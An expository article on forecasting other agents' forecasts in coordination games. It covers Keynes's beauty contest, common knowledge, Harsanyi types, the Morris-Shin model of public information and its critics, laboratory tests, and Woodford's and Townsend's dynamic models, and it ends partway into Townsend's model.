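# Forecasting other agents' forecasts: why coordination depends on it and how it fails

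## What a forecast of a forecast is and when an agent needs one

Many decisions work out well only if other people make compatible ones. A depositor is happy to leave money in a bank as long as the other depositors leave theirs, and a firm gains from a technical standard if its suppliers adopt the same one. In such cases an agent (a person, firm, computer program or anything else that chooses) has to predict what others will do. Their actions depend on their own predictions, so the agent has to forecast their forecasts. Economists have written about this problem since at least the 1930s, and most of the tools for analyzing it come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what several agents choose.

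The best-known example of a forecast of a forecast comes from *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), in which John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Competitors pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the one whose choice is closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A competitor therefore does better to pick the faces he thinks the others like than the ones he likes best. The others have the same incentive, so he ends up guessing what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Keynes called this the third degree, and he believed that some people practise "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees".

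In Keynes's financial example, a share costs 25. An investor believes that its prospective yield justifies a price of 30, but also that the market will value it at 20 in three months. Keynes argued that paying 25 is then not sensible. A patient buyer could still hold the share and eventually collect the 30. Keynes granted that such buyers exist and that it makes a vast difference to a market whether they predominate. He thought the odds were against them, because long-term estimates are hard to make, the strategy needs more resources and less borrowed money, and investment committees dislike people who look eccentric. How much an investor needs to know about other investors seems to depend on how soon he may have to sell to them.

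An agent's *first-order belief* is its belief about a fact of the world, such as whether a project will be profitable. A *second-order forecast* is its forecast of what another agent believes or predicts. A *higher-order belief* is any belief about beliefs, from the second order upwards. An agent's *belief hierarchy* consists of its first-order belief, its belief about the others' first-order beliefs, and so on without end.

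An action is a *best response* if no other action gives the agent a higher expected payoff, given what it believes the others will do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of actions, one for each agent, in which every action is a best response to the rest. In a *coordination game*, each agent does best by fitting its action to the others' actions. Such games often have several Nash equilibria, which makes coordination difficult.

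The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the store has four floors and the spouses are Liz and Robert. Meeting on any floor is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by going to an empty one instead. Robert should go to the second floor only if he has a high enough expectation that Liz will be there. She will be there only if she expects him, so he needs an expectation about her expectation. Hers in turn involves what she thinks he expects, and the chain never reaches a fact about the store that would settle where to go.

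### Two agents and a project

The department store example involves no fact about the world that anyone could get wrong. An example with such a fact, which everyone gets right, is more instructive.

Suppose that A and B each decide whether to join a project. They choose at the same time and cannot talk. Staying out pays 6 for certain. If the project is bad, joining pays nothing. If it is good, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each pair:

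| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **A stays out** | 6, 0 | 6, 6 |

An agent that thinks the project is good and puts probability *p* on the other agent joining expects 10*p* from joining. That beats the certain 6 from staying out only if *p* is above 0.6. Both agents joining and both staying out are Nash equilibria.

Now let both agents think the project good. A, however, believes that B gives only 0.5 to A thinking so. A's reasoning then runs like this:

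- B knows that A stays out if A thinks the project bad.
- So B puts at most 0.5 on A joining, and values joining at 5 or less.
- B therefore takes the 6 and stays out.
- With B out, joining would pay A nothing, so A stays out too.

A's only error is in forecasting B's forecast. A is right about the project and about B's opinion of it, and reasons soundly, but this one error is enough to lose the joint gain. If B foresees that A will stay out and stays out too, each agent gets 6 instead of 10. If B doesn't suspect that A has any doubts, B joins and gets 0, while A still gets 6. B then loses more than A, despite having been right about A's opinion of the project.

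A can stay out without being sure that B is doubtful in this way. Suppose A gives probability *q* to B being doubtful and 1 − *q* to B being confident enough to join. Joining is then worth 10(1 − *q*) to A, and A stays out whenever *q* exceeds 0.4, even if it thinks B is more likely to join than not.

If we count from the project itself, A's error is a third-order belief, because A believes that B doubts that A believes the project is good. It is also a second-order forecast, because A is forecasting another agent's prediction. Writers count from different starting points, which causes some confusion. John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, started from beliefs about the other player's payoffs, which makes A's error second-order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), a first-order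 belief is a belief about what the other player will do.

Both agents in the example could know for certain that the project is good and still fail in the same way. A fact is *mutual knowledge* if every agent knows it. It is *common knowledge* if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge describes a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

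A puzzle from the same entry suggests that this distinction has practical consequences. Two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and no one can see their own face. Everybody can see at least one messy face, but neither messy diner wipes, since each can suppose that he is clean and that the other sees no mess. Then the cook announces what everyone already knows, that at least one face is messy, and says he will ring a bell until all the messy diners have cleaned up. At the first ring nobody wipes. Each messy diner now reasons that if the other had been the only messy one, she would have realised it from the announcement and wiped her face. Since she did not, there must be a second messy face, and it must be his own. At the second ring both wipe their faces, which they would not have done without the announcement.

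If A openly declared that it thinks the project is good, that would also remove the doubt that keeps A out. Everyone could still stay out, since that remains an equilibrium. Private messages are less effective. In the electronic mail game, two parties keep confirming each other's confirmations, but no finite number of these messages produces common knowledge.

### When a forecast of behaviour is enough

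A's payoff depends on what B does, not on what B believes, so why should A consider B's beliefs? Kadane and Larkey argued in 1982 that in a game played once, the only part of a player's opinion that matters is the opinion about the opponent's behaviour. The passage appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic game theory.

This seems correct, and it narrows the problem. A's beliefs about B's beliefs matter only because they help A forecast B's action. If A can forecast that action another way, or doesn't need to forecast it, A doesn't need higher-order beliefs.

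An agent doesn't need to forecast others' forecasts when one action is best whatever the others do. If joining a good project in the example instead yielded 10 with others and 7 alone, joining it would beat the certain 6 either way. Game theorists call such an action *dominant*, and an agent that has one can ignore everyone else's beliefs.

Seeing the other agent's move also removes the need for a second-order forecast, at least for whoever moves last. If B commits publicly before A chooses, A can observe B's choice. But B must then predict A's response, which depends on whether A thinks the project is good, so B now needs the second-order forecast. Longer sequences require higher orders of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge includes David Hume's story of two farmers who could help each other with the harvest, one after the other. To predict the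 outcome, the farmer who moves first only needs to know that her neighbour is rational and knows the payoffs. In a four-move game, the same reasoning requires the first player to have fourth-order knowledge of the game.

An agent can sometimes predict what another will do from past behavior alone. Suppose A has watched B face twenty similar projects and join eighteen of them. A can estimate from this record that B will join the next one with probability 0.9. That is well above the 0.6 that A needs, so A can join without considering what B is thinking. Much everyday coordination presumably works like this. Past patterns can be enough even when they come from other people's opinions. Keynes repeated a claim that shares in American ice companies tended to sell at a higher price in summer, when profits were seasonally high. An investor who has noticed this can forecast the price from the calendar.

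Keynes thought that whole markets rest on something similar, a convention of assuming that the existing state of affairs will continue unless there are specific reasons to expect a change. While the convention holds, an investor has to worry only about genuine news in the near future, even if he has no idea what his shares will be worth in ten years.

Such a record only shows how B acted on the expectations B had at the time. B joined eighteen times because B's probability that A would join was above 0.6. That probability could fall from 0.95 to 0.65 without changing what B does, so the record would look as good as ever, but one more small drop would make B stay out. The probability could also fall suddenly. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that A is short of money, and B's probability that A will join drops from 0.9 to 0.5. A knows the report is false, and neither A's opinion of the project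 nor B's record has changed. Yet A should now expect B to stay out. A can't learn this from the twenty past projects and has to work out how the report changed B's forecast of A.

This is roughly what Keynes feared for conventional valuations. He thought they could change violently when opinion shifted, even over matters that make little difference to the yield, because there are "no strong roots of conviction" to hold them steady. The philosopher Don Ross describes a related problem in *Game Theory*, where a player may lose her reason to play an equilibrium she has learned from experience if she fears that the others have not learned it.

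Past frequencies can still be a sound basis for a forecast. If false reports about A appeared every year, and A had seen what B did after each one, A could forecast B's action from the report without considering B's beliefs. The method fails when other agents' information or expectations change in a way that the record does not cover, which is often when an agent most wants a forecast.

### How to write down a hierarchy without end

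When no such shortcut is available, an agent seems to face the entire hierarchy. Harsanyi blamed this "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" for the slow progress of the theory of games in which players lack information about one another. In one of his examples, two firms compete on price, and neither is sure of the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it thinks the second firm's costs are, on what it thinks the second firm thinks the first firm's costs are, and so on. The number of expectations also grows with the number of players. With *n* players, each has to form *n* − 1 expectations of the first order and (*n* − 1)² of the second, so one firm among ten would need 9 of the first order and 81 of the second.

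Harsanyi avoided listing every order of belief by giving each player a *type*, which fixes the player's payoffs, information, and the probabilities the player assigns to the other players' types. Each of those types has its own such probabilities, so the types determine all the higher-order beliefs.

The joining example needs three types to describe how things look to A. A is either Hopeful, and thinks the project is good, or Gloomy, and thinks it is bad. B is Doubtful, which means B thinks the project is good and gives probability 0.5 to each of A's types. Both of A's types are certain that B is Doubtful. These types determine A's whole hierarchy of beliefs. If A is Hopeful, A thinks the project is good and is sure that B thinks so too. A is also sure that B gives 0.5 to A thinking it is good, and that B is sure that A is sure that B thinks it is good. The hierarchy continues in this way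 indefinitely. Gloomy stays out, so Doubtful stays out, and therefore Hopeful stays out too.

The real B has no such doubt, so a full description needs a further type of B, to which A gives probability zero. Harsanyi's main model does not allow this error. He assumed that all the players' probabilities derive from one joint distribution over types, which every player knows, as though a lottery had assigned the types and each player had seen only its own. A player can then guess wrong, but cannot rule out a combination that the lottery might have drawn. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose probabilities do not derive from one joint distribution, and this extension covers the mistaken A.

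Do types lose anything that the hierarchy contained? Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir answered this in 1985 by starting from the hierarchies. For two agents the construction goes as follows. Let *X*₀ be the set of possible facts, here good and bad, and let Δ(*X*) stand for all the probability distributions on a set *X*. A first-order belief is a member of Δ(*X*₀). A second-order belief has to cover the facts together with the other agent's first-order belief, so it is a distribution on *X*₁ = *X*₀ × Δ(*X*₀). Each further level repeats the step:

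*X*ₙ = *X*ₙ₋₁ × Δ(*X*ₙ₋₁)

A hierarchy consists of one distribution for each level. The levels must agree, so that what the second-order belief implies about the project equals the first-order belief, and likewise further up. The collection of all hierarchies whose levels agree is itself a space of types. Theorists call a space that contains all the others a *universal type space*, and a small model like the one with Hopeful, Gloomy and Doubtful is part of it.

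Whether this always works depends on the mathematical setting. Mertens and Zamir put topological conditions on the set of facts, restricting which facts count as close to one another. Pintér (2018), in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, proves that without such conditions, types can represent every hierarchy. According to an earlier result of his, every hierarchy still corresponds to a type with such conditions, but no single topological space contains all the others.

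Types make it possible to write down an endless hierarchy of beliefs, but they don't help an agent find out what the hierarchy is. Somebody still has to supply the 0.5, which was the mistake in the example. The choice of types is also a substantive assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic game theory explains, including only certain types in a model means assuming that the players themselves consider only those beliefs possible. In addition, a standard type has beliefs at every order, whereas a real person may think about what others think without ever considering what they think he thinks. Kets (2021), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, therefore generalises Harsanyi's types to players who reason to any depth, finite or infinite. How soon people stop is an empirical question, usually studied with the guessing game.

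## How errors carry through when agents want to match the average

In the joining example, A's mistaken forecast mattered only because it was large enough to push A across a threshold. In many coordination problems, actions change more gradually. A firm may set its price slightly higher because it expects its competitors to do so, and a small error about their expectations then shifts its price slightly too. For such problems, we can calculate how much each order of belief matters and how far a given error moves everyone's actions.

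The usual model comes from Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, who based it on Keynes's newspaper competition. A very large number of agents each choose a number. Each agent wants its number to be close to θ, an unknown state of the world, and also close to the numbers that the others choose. Agent *i*, who chooses *a*ᵢ, gets the payoff

*u*ᵢ = −(1 − *r*)(*a*ᵢ − θ)² − *r*(*L*ᵢ − *L̄*)

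Here *L*ᵢ is the average squared distance between *i*'s action and everyone else's, and *L̄* is the average of *L*ᵢ across all agents. Subtracting *L̄* makes matching a zero-sum contest, in which agents who guess the others' actions well gain at the expense of those who guess badly. No single agent can change *L̄*, so it has no effect on behaviour, but it matters when judging whether the group as a whole is better off.

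The action that maximises this payoff is

*a*ᵢ = (1 − *r*)*E*ᵢ(θ) + *rE*ᵢ(*ā*)

where *E*ᵢ stands for agent *i*'s expectation and *ā* is the average action. The constant *r*, which lies between 0 and 1 in this model, is the *weight on others' actions*. An agent that expects the average action to be one unit higher raises its own action by *r*.

Morris and Shin show that the same equation arises in a model of prices by Robert Lucas and Edmund Phelps, in which goods trade on many separate islands. Sellers on an island supply *b* more units for each one-unit increase in the gap between the local price and the average price they expect elsewhere. Buyers demand *c* fewer units for each one-unit rise in the local price. The price that balances supply and demand then follows the equation above, with *r* = *b*/(*b* + *c*). So *r* is high when sellers respond to relative prices much more strongly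 than buyers respond to the local price.

### How much each order of belief counts

The agent's forecast of *ā* is a forecast of other agents' actions, and those agents follow the same equation. If Ē stands for the average expectation across agents, the average action is (1 − *r*)Ē(θ) + *r*Ē(*ā*). Putting this into agent *i*'s equation gives

*a*ᵢ = (1 − *r*)*E*ᵢ(θ) + (1 − *r*)*rE*ᵢ(Ē(θ)) + *r*²*E*ᵢ(Ē(*ā*))

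The last term still contains *ā*, so we can substitute again, and keep going:

*a*ᵢ = (1 − *r*)[*E*ᵢ(θ) + *rE*ᵢ(Ē(θ)) + *r*²*E*ᵢ(Ē(Ē(θ))) + …]

The agent's own estimate of θ has weight 1 − *r*. Its expectation of the others' average estimate has weight (1 − *r*)*r*, and in general the *k*-th-order expectation has weight (1 − *r*)*r*ᵏ⁻¹. The weights add up to 1, and all the orders above the *k*-th together have weight *r*ᵏ. The orders above the fifth therefore have 3% of the weight at *r* = 0.5, 33% at *r* = 0.8 and 77% at *r* = 0.95. An agent can ignore the higher orders without much loss when *r* is moderate, but not when *r* is so close to 1 that matching is nearly all that matters.

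The argument has a small gap because the substitution works only if the leftover term shrinks to zero. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, noticed that Morris and Shin had assumed this. Although *r*ᵏ shrinks, the expectation it multiplies might grow, since the model doesn't limit the size of actions. Bounding actions closes the gap.

### Why public signals get extra weight

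Suppose that the agents have no prior opinion about θ and that each agent then receives two signals. All agents see the *public signal*, *y*, and know that all see it. Only agent *i* sees the *private signal* *x*ᵢ. Each signal equals θ plus a normally distributed random error, and the errors are independent. A signal's *precision* is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The public signal has precision α, and each private signal has precision β.

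Agent *i*'s best estimate of θ is then (α*y* + β*x*ᵢ)/(α + β), which gives its private signal weight μ = β/(α + β). The others' average estimate puts weight 1 − μ on *y*, which *i* also sees, and μ on the average of their private signals, which *i* does not see. Those signals average out to θ, so *i* uses its own estimate of θ in their place. Its private signal has weight μ in that estimate, and therefore only μ² in its expectation of the others' average estimate. Each further order of expectation multiplies the weight by μ again.

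The table shows the effect for an agent that sees a public signal of 110 and an equally precise private signal of 100, with *r* = 0.8.

| Order of expectation | Weight on the private signal | Expectation | Weight in the agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 105 | 0.20 |
| Second | 1/4 | 107.5 | 0.16 |
| Third | 1/8 | 108.75 | 0.13 |
| Fourth | 1/16 | 109.4 | 0.10 |
| All higher orders | 1/32 or less | 109.7 to 110 | 0.41 |

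Adding up all the orders gives the private signal's weight in the action:

(1 − *r*)(μ + *r*μ² + *r*²μ³ + …) = (1 − *r*)μ/(1 − *r*μ) = β(1 − *r*)/(α + β(1 − *r*))

With α = β = 1 and *r* = 0.8, the weight on the private signal is 0.2/1.2, or 1/6. An agent that only wanted to estimate θ would give it a weight of 1/2. The agent in the table chooses about 108.3, although its best estimate of θ is 105.

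Now suppose θ is really 100, so the public signal is 10 too high. The errors in the private signals cancel out across the population, so the average estimate is 105 and the average action is 108.3. The desire to match has increased the effect of the public error from 5 to 8.3. Morris and Shin call this overreaction, though none of the agents has made a mistake. They all know that the public signal is no more accurate than their own, but they give it more weight because it is a better guide to what the others will do.

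### What happens when the forecasts themselves are wrong

To isolate mistakes about other agents, suppose everyone has the same estimate *m* of θ and this is common knowledge. Everyone should then choose *m*.

Suppose one agent wrongly thinks that all the others commonly hold an estimate that is *b* too high. It thinks that each of them estimates *m* + *b*, that each believes the rest do too, and so on. It therefore expects an average action of *m* + *b*, and chooses

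(1 − *r*)*m* + *r*(*m* + *b*) = *m* + *rb*

If *b* is 10 and *r* is 0.8, the agent's action is 8 too high, even though its estimate of θ is correct.

The effect is much smaller if the error is confined to the second order. Suppose the agent thinks that the others each estimate *m* + *b*, but that each of them believes the rest estimate *m*. It then expects them to choose *m* + (1 − *r*)*b*, so its own action moves by *r*(1 − *r*)*b*, which is 1.6 instead of 8. Most of the shift in the first case came from the agent's belief that the wrong estimate was common ground. When *r* is high, being wrong about what a group takes for granted is apparently worse than being equally wrong about what its members privately think.

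An error that all agents share feeds back on itself. Suppose every agent overpredicts the actual average action by ε. Each then chooses (1 − *r*)*m* + *r*(*ā* + ε). Since they all choose the same number, that number is also *ā*, and solving for it gives

*ā* = *m* + *r*ε/(1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.8, all actions rise by 4ε. The error first raises everyone's action by *r*ε. This raises the average, so forecasts that still exceed it by ε must rise too, which adds *r*²ε, then *r*³ε, and so on. The total rise is only ε/3 at *r* = 0.25 and ε at *r* = 0.5, but it reaches 9ε at *r* = 0.9.

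Good forecasting records can therefore hide a large collective error. At *r* = 0.8, if everybody's forecast of the average is 2 too high, the average itself ends up 8 too high.

The two formulas are consistent. Suppose all agents make the first mistake, so that each believes the others commonly hold an estimate 10 too high. They expect an average of *m* + 10 and all choose *m* + 8. Their forecasts miss the actual average by 2, and 4 times 2 is 8. A shared false belief about others is thus nearly self-fulfilling when *r* is high. The outcome is close to what the agents expected, so they may be slow to discover their mistake.

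Others' errors also affect agents who forecast correctly. If a quarter of the agents overpredict the average by 10 and the rest predict it exactly, then at *r* = 0.8 the average action rises by 10. The agents who overpredict raise their actions by 16. Those who predict exactly raise theirs by 8, because they correctly foresee a higher average and want to be near it. Similarly, Keynes's investor has to take the market's valuation into account, even when it is mistaken, if he may soon need to sell.

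If some agents overpredict and others underpredict by the same amount, the average stays at *m*. Each agent still misses by *r* times its own error, but the errors do not compound. Only the part of the error that agents share causes feedback.

#### When agents want to differ

In some situations an agent does less when it expects others to do more. For example, a firm that expects its rivals to produce more will usually cut its own output. The weight *r* is then negative, which reverses the feedback. At *r* = −0.8, a single agent that overpredicts the average by ε lowers its action by 0.8ε. If all agents overpredict it by ε, the formula gives a fall in the average of only 0.44ε. Their initial cuts lower the average, which lowers their forecasts, so they reverse much of the cut. For any negative *r*, the average moves by less than the shared error.

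The shift in signal weights also reverses. With equally precise signals and *r* = −0.8, the private signal gets a weight of 0.64 instead of 1/2. In the general pattern Angeletos and Pavan describe, agents who want to match make the average action more volatile because they all respond to the same public errors, while agents who want to differ make actions more spread out.

### Can more public information do harm?

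If agents give public signals too much weight, a central bank or statistical office might do harm by publishing a noisy figure. Morris and Shin note that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade balance reports because of a feeling that noise in the monthly figures was making markets too volatile.

In their model, one agent's gain from matching is another's loss. These gains and losses cancel out when we add up everyone's payoff, so welfare depends only on how close actions are to θ. The expected squared distance, which we can call the loss, is

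[α + β(1 − *r*)²]/[α + β(1 − *r*)]²

A more precise private signal always reduces this loss. A more precise public signal increases it if α/β is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), which can only happen if *r* is above 1/2. The following figures are for *r* = 0.8 and β = 1. The last column shows the loss if agents instead used their best estimates of θ.

| Precision of the public signal (α) | Weight agents give it | Loss | Loss with best estimates |
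|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.56 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The public signal in the second row has about an eighth of the precision of a private signal, yet agents give it more than a third of the weight, so they end up further from θ than if they had never seen it. A precise public signal still helps, but less than it would if nobody cared about matching the average.

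#### Svensson's objection

Commentators took the result as an argument for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment with the same main title, argued that the model supports the opposite conclusion. The expression (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) is at most 1/8, at *r* = 3/4, so making the public signal slightly more precise can do harm only if its error variance is more than eight times that of an individual agent's private signal. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private agent. He also cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

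A bank does better to publish a signal than to stay silent if the signal's precision, α, is above β(2*r* − 1), where β is the precision of a private signal. This threshold is always less than β, so a public signal as precise as a private one is better than none, whatever the value of *r*.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in *Social Value of Public Information*, their reply to Svensson. They added that when *r* is close to 1, a public signal may need to be nearly as precise as the private signal to be worth publishing. At *r* = 0.95, for instance, it needs at least 90% of the private signal's precision.

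They also questioned the assumption that the errors in different signals are independent. If a mistaken conventional wisdom is widespread, private signals contain some of the same error, and the central bank's information may too. In their example, two agents have *r* = 0.5 and private signals that share an error. The bank has two signals, only one of which contains that error. It can publish its best estimate from both signals, or only the signal without the shared error.

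The result depends on how much of the shared error the bank's first signal contains. If that signal contains twice as much of the error as the private signals do, the best estimate is twice as precise as the clean signal, but publishing it leads to a loss of 0.39 instead of 0.35. If it contains the same amount as the private signals, which Svensson considered a more sensible benchmark, publishing the best estimate reduces the loss to 0.20. The example shows that publishing a more precise estimate can increase the loss, but not that this is common, and Morris and his co-authors called for more systematic study.

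Svensson seems right about the original model when the subject is the overall state of the economy. His case is weaker on subjects where a central bank is no better informed than others. Morris and Shin themselves distinguished a bank's own intentions, which it knows well, from the proper level of share prices, about which it may know no more than anyone else. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, also argued that the case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger once the model includes a central bank that influences the economy through its policy actions as well as its announcements.

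#### When matching is good for everyone

The dispute so far rests on the assumption that matching is worthless to the group. Angeletos and Pavan dropped this assumption and studied a wide class of payoffs. They compared the weight agents actually put on others' actions, *r*, with the weight that would be best for the group, *r\**. This is the weight a planner would choose if they could tell agents how to respond to their signals but could not pass information between them. The planner would choose a high *r\** if differences between agents' actions harm the group, and a low one if swings in the average action do.

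In Morris and Shin's model *r\** is zero, so any positive *r* is too high. Other cases look quite different:

- When firms invest in a new sector and each firm's investment makes the others' more profitable, *r\** is twice *r*. Firms ignore the benefit to others, so they respond too little to public news.
- In several models of price setting, differences between firms' prices are themselves wasteful. This also pushes *r\** above *r*.

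If agents would act efficiently when they all knew θ, more precise public information always helps when *r* is positive and no higher than *r\**. It can do harm when *r* exceeds *r\**, because it makes agents' errors more alike as well as smaller. Smaller errors are always good in such cases, but more similar errors may not be.

If agents would act inefficiently even with full knowledge, information can do harm even when they have no desire to match the average. Suppose firms invest more after a favourable shock, but the investment imposes costs on others worth more than half of the private return from the shock. Helping firms predict the shock then reduces welfare, even when *r* is zero. A strong market reaction to public information is therefore not enough to tell whether there is too much of it, because that also depends on how much the reaction harms other people.

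### A laboratory test

All these results assume that people reason through every order of belief. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, tested this assumption in 18 sessions with 288 participants, mostly students in Strasbourg.

In each round, the computer paired participants at random and drew a hidden number between 50 and 450. Both members of a pair saw the same public hint, and each also saw a private one. Each hint was within 10 of the hidden number, with all values equally likely, so the two hints were equally informative. Participants then chose a number and lost points according to its squared distance from the hidden number, from their partner's choice, or from both. The experimenters varied the penalties to set *r* to 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Participants saw the hidden number, their partner's choice and their own payoff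 after every round.

There were only two players, and the errors were uniform instead of normal, but the equilibrium weight on the public hint is still 1/(2 − *r*), as in the formula above with α = β. At *r* = 1, any rule that both players follow is an equilibrium, but following the public hint is the obvious one, and the weight given by the formula also approaches 1 as *r* approaches 1. The table gives the average weights on the public hint. For *r* above 0, they come from the second half of the rounds, when participants had some practice.

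| *r* | Equilibrium weight | Twelve standard sessions | Six control sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

When only the hidden number mattered, participants weighed the hints almost exactly as they should. As *r* rose, they gave the public hint more weight, but less than predicted. At *r* = 0.5, their shift was only about a third of the predicted size in the standard sessions and about a fifth in the control sessions. Practice did not bring them closer to equilibrium at *r* = 0.25 or 0.5. Most groups still gave private hints some weight at *r* = 1, where those hints are useless to a pair that can follow the public one.

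The public hint was still very valuable for matching. In three control sessions, participants played the *r* = 1 game with only private hints and earned about 10 points per round out of a possible 100. When they later played with both kinds of hint, they earned about 88. Experience could explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

Participants may have relied too little on the public hint because they misjudged what their partner believed. Cornand and Heinemann also asked them to estimate the hidden number and to guess their partner's estimate. The private hint should have a weight of 0.5 in the first answer and 0.25 in the second. In the control sessions, where these questions came early, the weights were 0.51 and 0.43, so participants guessed their partner's estimate almost as if the partner had seen the same private hint they had. In the standard sessions, where the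 questions came after the matching games, the second weight was 0.28, much closer to the correct value. Playing the games may have taught people what they could infer about others from the public hint, though the two kinds of session also used different payoffs for these questions.

This error in second-order forecasts seems to explain only part of the behaviour. In the working paper, the experimenters calculated how each group would have played if it had made the same kind of error at every order but otherwise reasoned perfectly. In 22 of 24 groups, members put more weight on the private hint than this calculation predicted. Most groups behaved as though their members had used at most two steps of level-k reasoning. In the abstract of the journal version, Cornand and Heinemann (2013) mention only the forecasting error, that people underestimate what public signals reveal about others' beliefs.

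*Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019) also found experimentally that people reacted to public disclosures as theory predicts, but more weakly. The paper attributes the weaker reactions partly to limited reasoning and partly to inattention to the disclosures.

These findings also bear on the welfare dispute. Cornand and Heinemann showed that in Morris and Shin's model, a more precise public signal never does harm if agents reason through only two steps. For *r* = 0.8, β = 1 and α = 0.12, the loss is 0.95 for these agents, 1.56 in equilibrium and 1 with no public signal. With a third step, harm becomes possible again, but only if private signals are at least five times as precise as the public one. The experiment suggests that the equilibrium formula overstates how strongly ordinary people respond to public news, but it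 doesn't rule out harm in financial markets, because professional traders may well reason further than students who have just learned the rules of a game.

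## Forecasts that change over time and the infinite regress

Agents in the matching game choose once, and nobody's behaviour affects the signals they receive. Firms and investors usually choose repeatedly, and much of what they know comes from watching what others did. This adds two difficulties. A group can take a long time to adjust to a change, even when its members have mostly noticed it. And because other people's behaviour reflects their beliefs, an agent may have to estimate those beliefs to interpret what it sees.

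### How matching slows adjustment

Woodford (2001), in *Imperfect Common Knowledge and the Effects of Monetary Policy*, studied the delay in a model of firms that set prices. He wanted to explain why a rise in total spending increases output for a while instead of only raising all prices in proportion. Robert Lucas had attributed this to firms not knowing at first how much spending has changed. In Lucas's model, everyone learns the figure one period later, and the effect on output then ends. Critics replied that money supply figures come out within weeks, while the measured effects last for many quarters. In one study that Woodford cites, output peaked six quarters after an unexpected cut in interest rates.

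Woodford changed two of Lucas's assumptions. In Woodford's model, firms want their prices to be close to other firms' prices as well as in line with total spending. This gives the matching equation from the previous section, with total spending in place of θ. The firms also never learn total spending exactly. Each gets a noisy private reading every period and combines it with all its earlier ones. Woodford justifies this by arguing that managers have limited attention, so a published figure does not help those who barely look at it.

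In the simplest version, spending changes each period by a random amount with variance σᵤ², and each change is permanent. The errors in firms' readings have variance σᵥ². Firms understand the model and make the best possible use of their readings. Woodford shows that the average price then closes a fixed share *k* of the gap between spending and prices in every period (all measured in logarithms), where

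*k* = ½[√(γ² + 4γ) − γ] and γ = (1 − *r*)σᵤ²/σᵥ²

If spending rises by *u*, the gap is (1 − *k*)*u* in the same period, (1 − *k*)²*u* in the next, and so on. Output is above its normal level by the size of the gap.

When *r* is zero, *k* is the speed at which firms' average estimate of spending catches up with actual spending. A higher *r* slows price adjustment exactly as if the precision of every private signal were multiplied by 1 − *r*. The static formula discounts private signals by the same factor. The table shows *k* for several values of *r*.

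| *r* | Share of the gap closed each period, if σᵥ² = σᵤ² | Gap left after five periods | Share closed each period, if readings are ten times as precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1% | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 11% | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 33% | 0.50 |

A weak desire to match makes little difference, but a strong one causes a long delay. In the last column, firms' readings are so precise that their average estimate covers 92% of a change in spending straight away. Yet at *r* = 0.95 prices cover only half of it, because firms doubt that the others have noticed.

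This doubt is reasonable, since a firm learns more from its readings about spending than about other firms' estimates. We can calculate from Woodford's equations that, when σᵥ² = σᵤ², the average estimate of spending moves by 62% of a change in spending in the period when the change occurs. The average expectation of that average moves by 45%, and the next two orders of expectation move by 36% and 30%. The higher *r* is, the more prices depend on these slower, higher-order expectations.

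Slow price adjustment alone is not evidence for this explanation. Woodford points out that when changes in spending are permanent and unpredictable, his model produces the same paths for output and inflation as a standard model in which firms only occasionally reset their prices. The two models differ when growth in spending tends to persist, and he argues that his fits the data better in that case. He also has to assume that price setters ignore their own firm's sales, which would help them estimate demand.

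### When a short list is enough

Prices in Woodford's model depend on every order of expectation, but firms only need to track two quantities, spending and the price level. The price level is the weighted sum of all the orders, so a firm that can forecast it doesn't need the separate terms.

Huo and Takayama (2024), in *Rational Expectations Models with Higher-Order Beliefs*, prove that this works much more generally. If signals follow autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) processes, in which each value depends on a limited number of past values and shocks, a finite list of quantities is always enough to describe how the group behaves. Writing down every higher-order expectation would still take an infinite list, but behaviour depends only on a weighted average of them.

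The theorem covers signals from outside the group, such as readings of total spending. If agents learn from prices or output, which depend on other agents' decisions, a finite list may not be enough.

### Townsend's regress

Townsend (1983) studied this case in *Forecasting the Forecasts of Others*. In his model, firms in separate markets choose their capital for the next period, and adjusting it quickly is expensive. Demand in each market has a lasting part, which all markets share, and a temporary local part. Firms know the total demand in their own market but not how much of it comes from each part. They want to know the shared part because it will affect future demand, and prices in other markets contain information about it.

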